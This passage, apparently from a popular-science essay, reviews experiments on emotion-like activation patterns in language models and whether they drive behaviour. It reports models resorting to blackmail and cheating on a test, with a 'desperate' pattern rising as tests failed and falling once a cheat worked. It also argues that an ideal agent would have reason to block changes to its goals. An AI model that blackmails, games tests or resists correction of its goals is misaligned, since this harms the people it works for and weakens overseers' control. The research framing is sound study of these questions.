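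The model's internal activity just before it answered contained enough information for a simple statistical classifier to tell pain from sadness at least 98% of the time. After a little training on the task, the same model named the added state correctly every time. But when Ferrara trained two smaller models on some states and tested them on others, the models rarely recognised the new states and often mislabelled sadness as pain. The training may have created a narrow new skill instead of uncovering an ability to introspect.

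The models' answers may not have mentioned pain because the steering had stopped by then. Ferrara therefore ran a version that kept the pain direction on throughout. At about the strength used in the button experiments, the answers named pain in no more than 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, the answers often broke down into expressions of misery, but this also happened when the models were asked to judge the tone of a neutral passage by someone else, so these answers were hardly reports about the models themselves.

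People don't always report their own states accurately either. Lowering volunteers' serotonin changed how they responded to unfair offers without changing the mood they reported. But most people in severe pain can say so. When a language model denies having emotions that cloud its decisions, as Sophia did in Geneva, the denial is almost no evidence about whether its internal states are affecting its choices, because training could produce either a denial or a sincere-sounding "yes".

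### From steering to ordinary behaviour

In these experiments, researchers artificially strengthen a pattern of activity inside the model. This shows how the pattern can affect the model's choices, but not how often it does so without intervention. In the pain studies, hostile users activated the pain direction without any steering, but when Tagliabue and colleagues offered the destructive button in conversations where the user insulted, dismissed or tried to disorient the model, it chose that button in 0 of 560 cases. The steering also worked only within a narrow range. At half the usual strength, most choices were close to normal, and at one and a half times the usual strength, they depended on which button came first.

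There is better evidence that "desperate" matters in ordinary use. Sofroniew and colleagues found that, without steering, its activation rose as the model repeatedly failed a test and fell once a cheat worked. It also rose during a long programming job when the model noted how much of its text allowance it had used. They wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario, and those that activated "desperate" more strongly tended to produce more blackmail. This correlation doesn't show that the activation caused the blackmail, since a more desperate story could cause both.

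Weakening the "desperate" pattern provides better evidence that it affects the unsteered model's behavior. Blackmail fell from 22% to 0% and cheating on the list task from 30% to 0%, though little should have changed if the pattern played no part. This still isn't conclusive, because the pattern may have been weakened too much. Suppose it has a strength of 1 in a dull conversation and 3 in the blackmail scenario. Subtracting 2 would remove what the scenario added, but subtracting 5 would leave the model at −2, a state it might never reach by itself. A cleaner experiment would remove only the rise caused by the scenario and measure how much blackmail remained.

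Users can also affect a model without access to its internals. Telling Qwen3-4B that it was afraid was enough to stop it gambling. Whether we call that fear or obedience, someone relying on the model for financial advice would have got worse advice because of a sentence unrelated to the investment.

None of these models is an ideal reasoning agent, but how much this matters depends on which version of the popular claim we are testing. The experiments found several machines that have no serotonin and still make different choices under an emotion-like state. The chemical version of the claim is about machines, so any one of these is a counterexample to it, however far the machine falls short of the ideal.

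Emotion-like states in language models don't refute the more ambitious claim that an agent could pursue goals well without any affect. The models probably have these states because they learned from people who have emotions. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human writing, so it would not have had that reason to represent desperation. But perhaps any bounded agent needs some state that makes it take bigger risks as its time runs out, and would develop one without human examples. Experiments on models trained on human writing can't settle this, because those models have already learned from human examples.

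An ideal reasoning agent is immune to distraction by definition, and no experiment on a flawed machine could show otherwise. But its goals could still be changed from outside. Steering with "blissful" changed how the model ranked activities. If someone changed an ideal agent's utility function in the same way, it would pursue its new goals as faultlessly as it had pursued the old ones. Like the woman who refuses heroin, it would have had good reason to prevent the change beforehand, but afterward its rationality would give it no reason to undo it.
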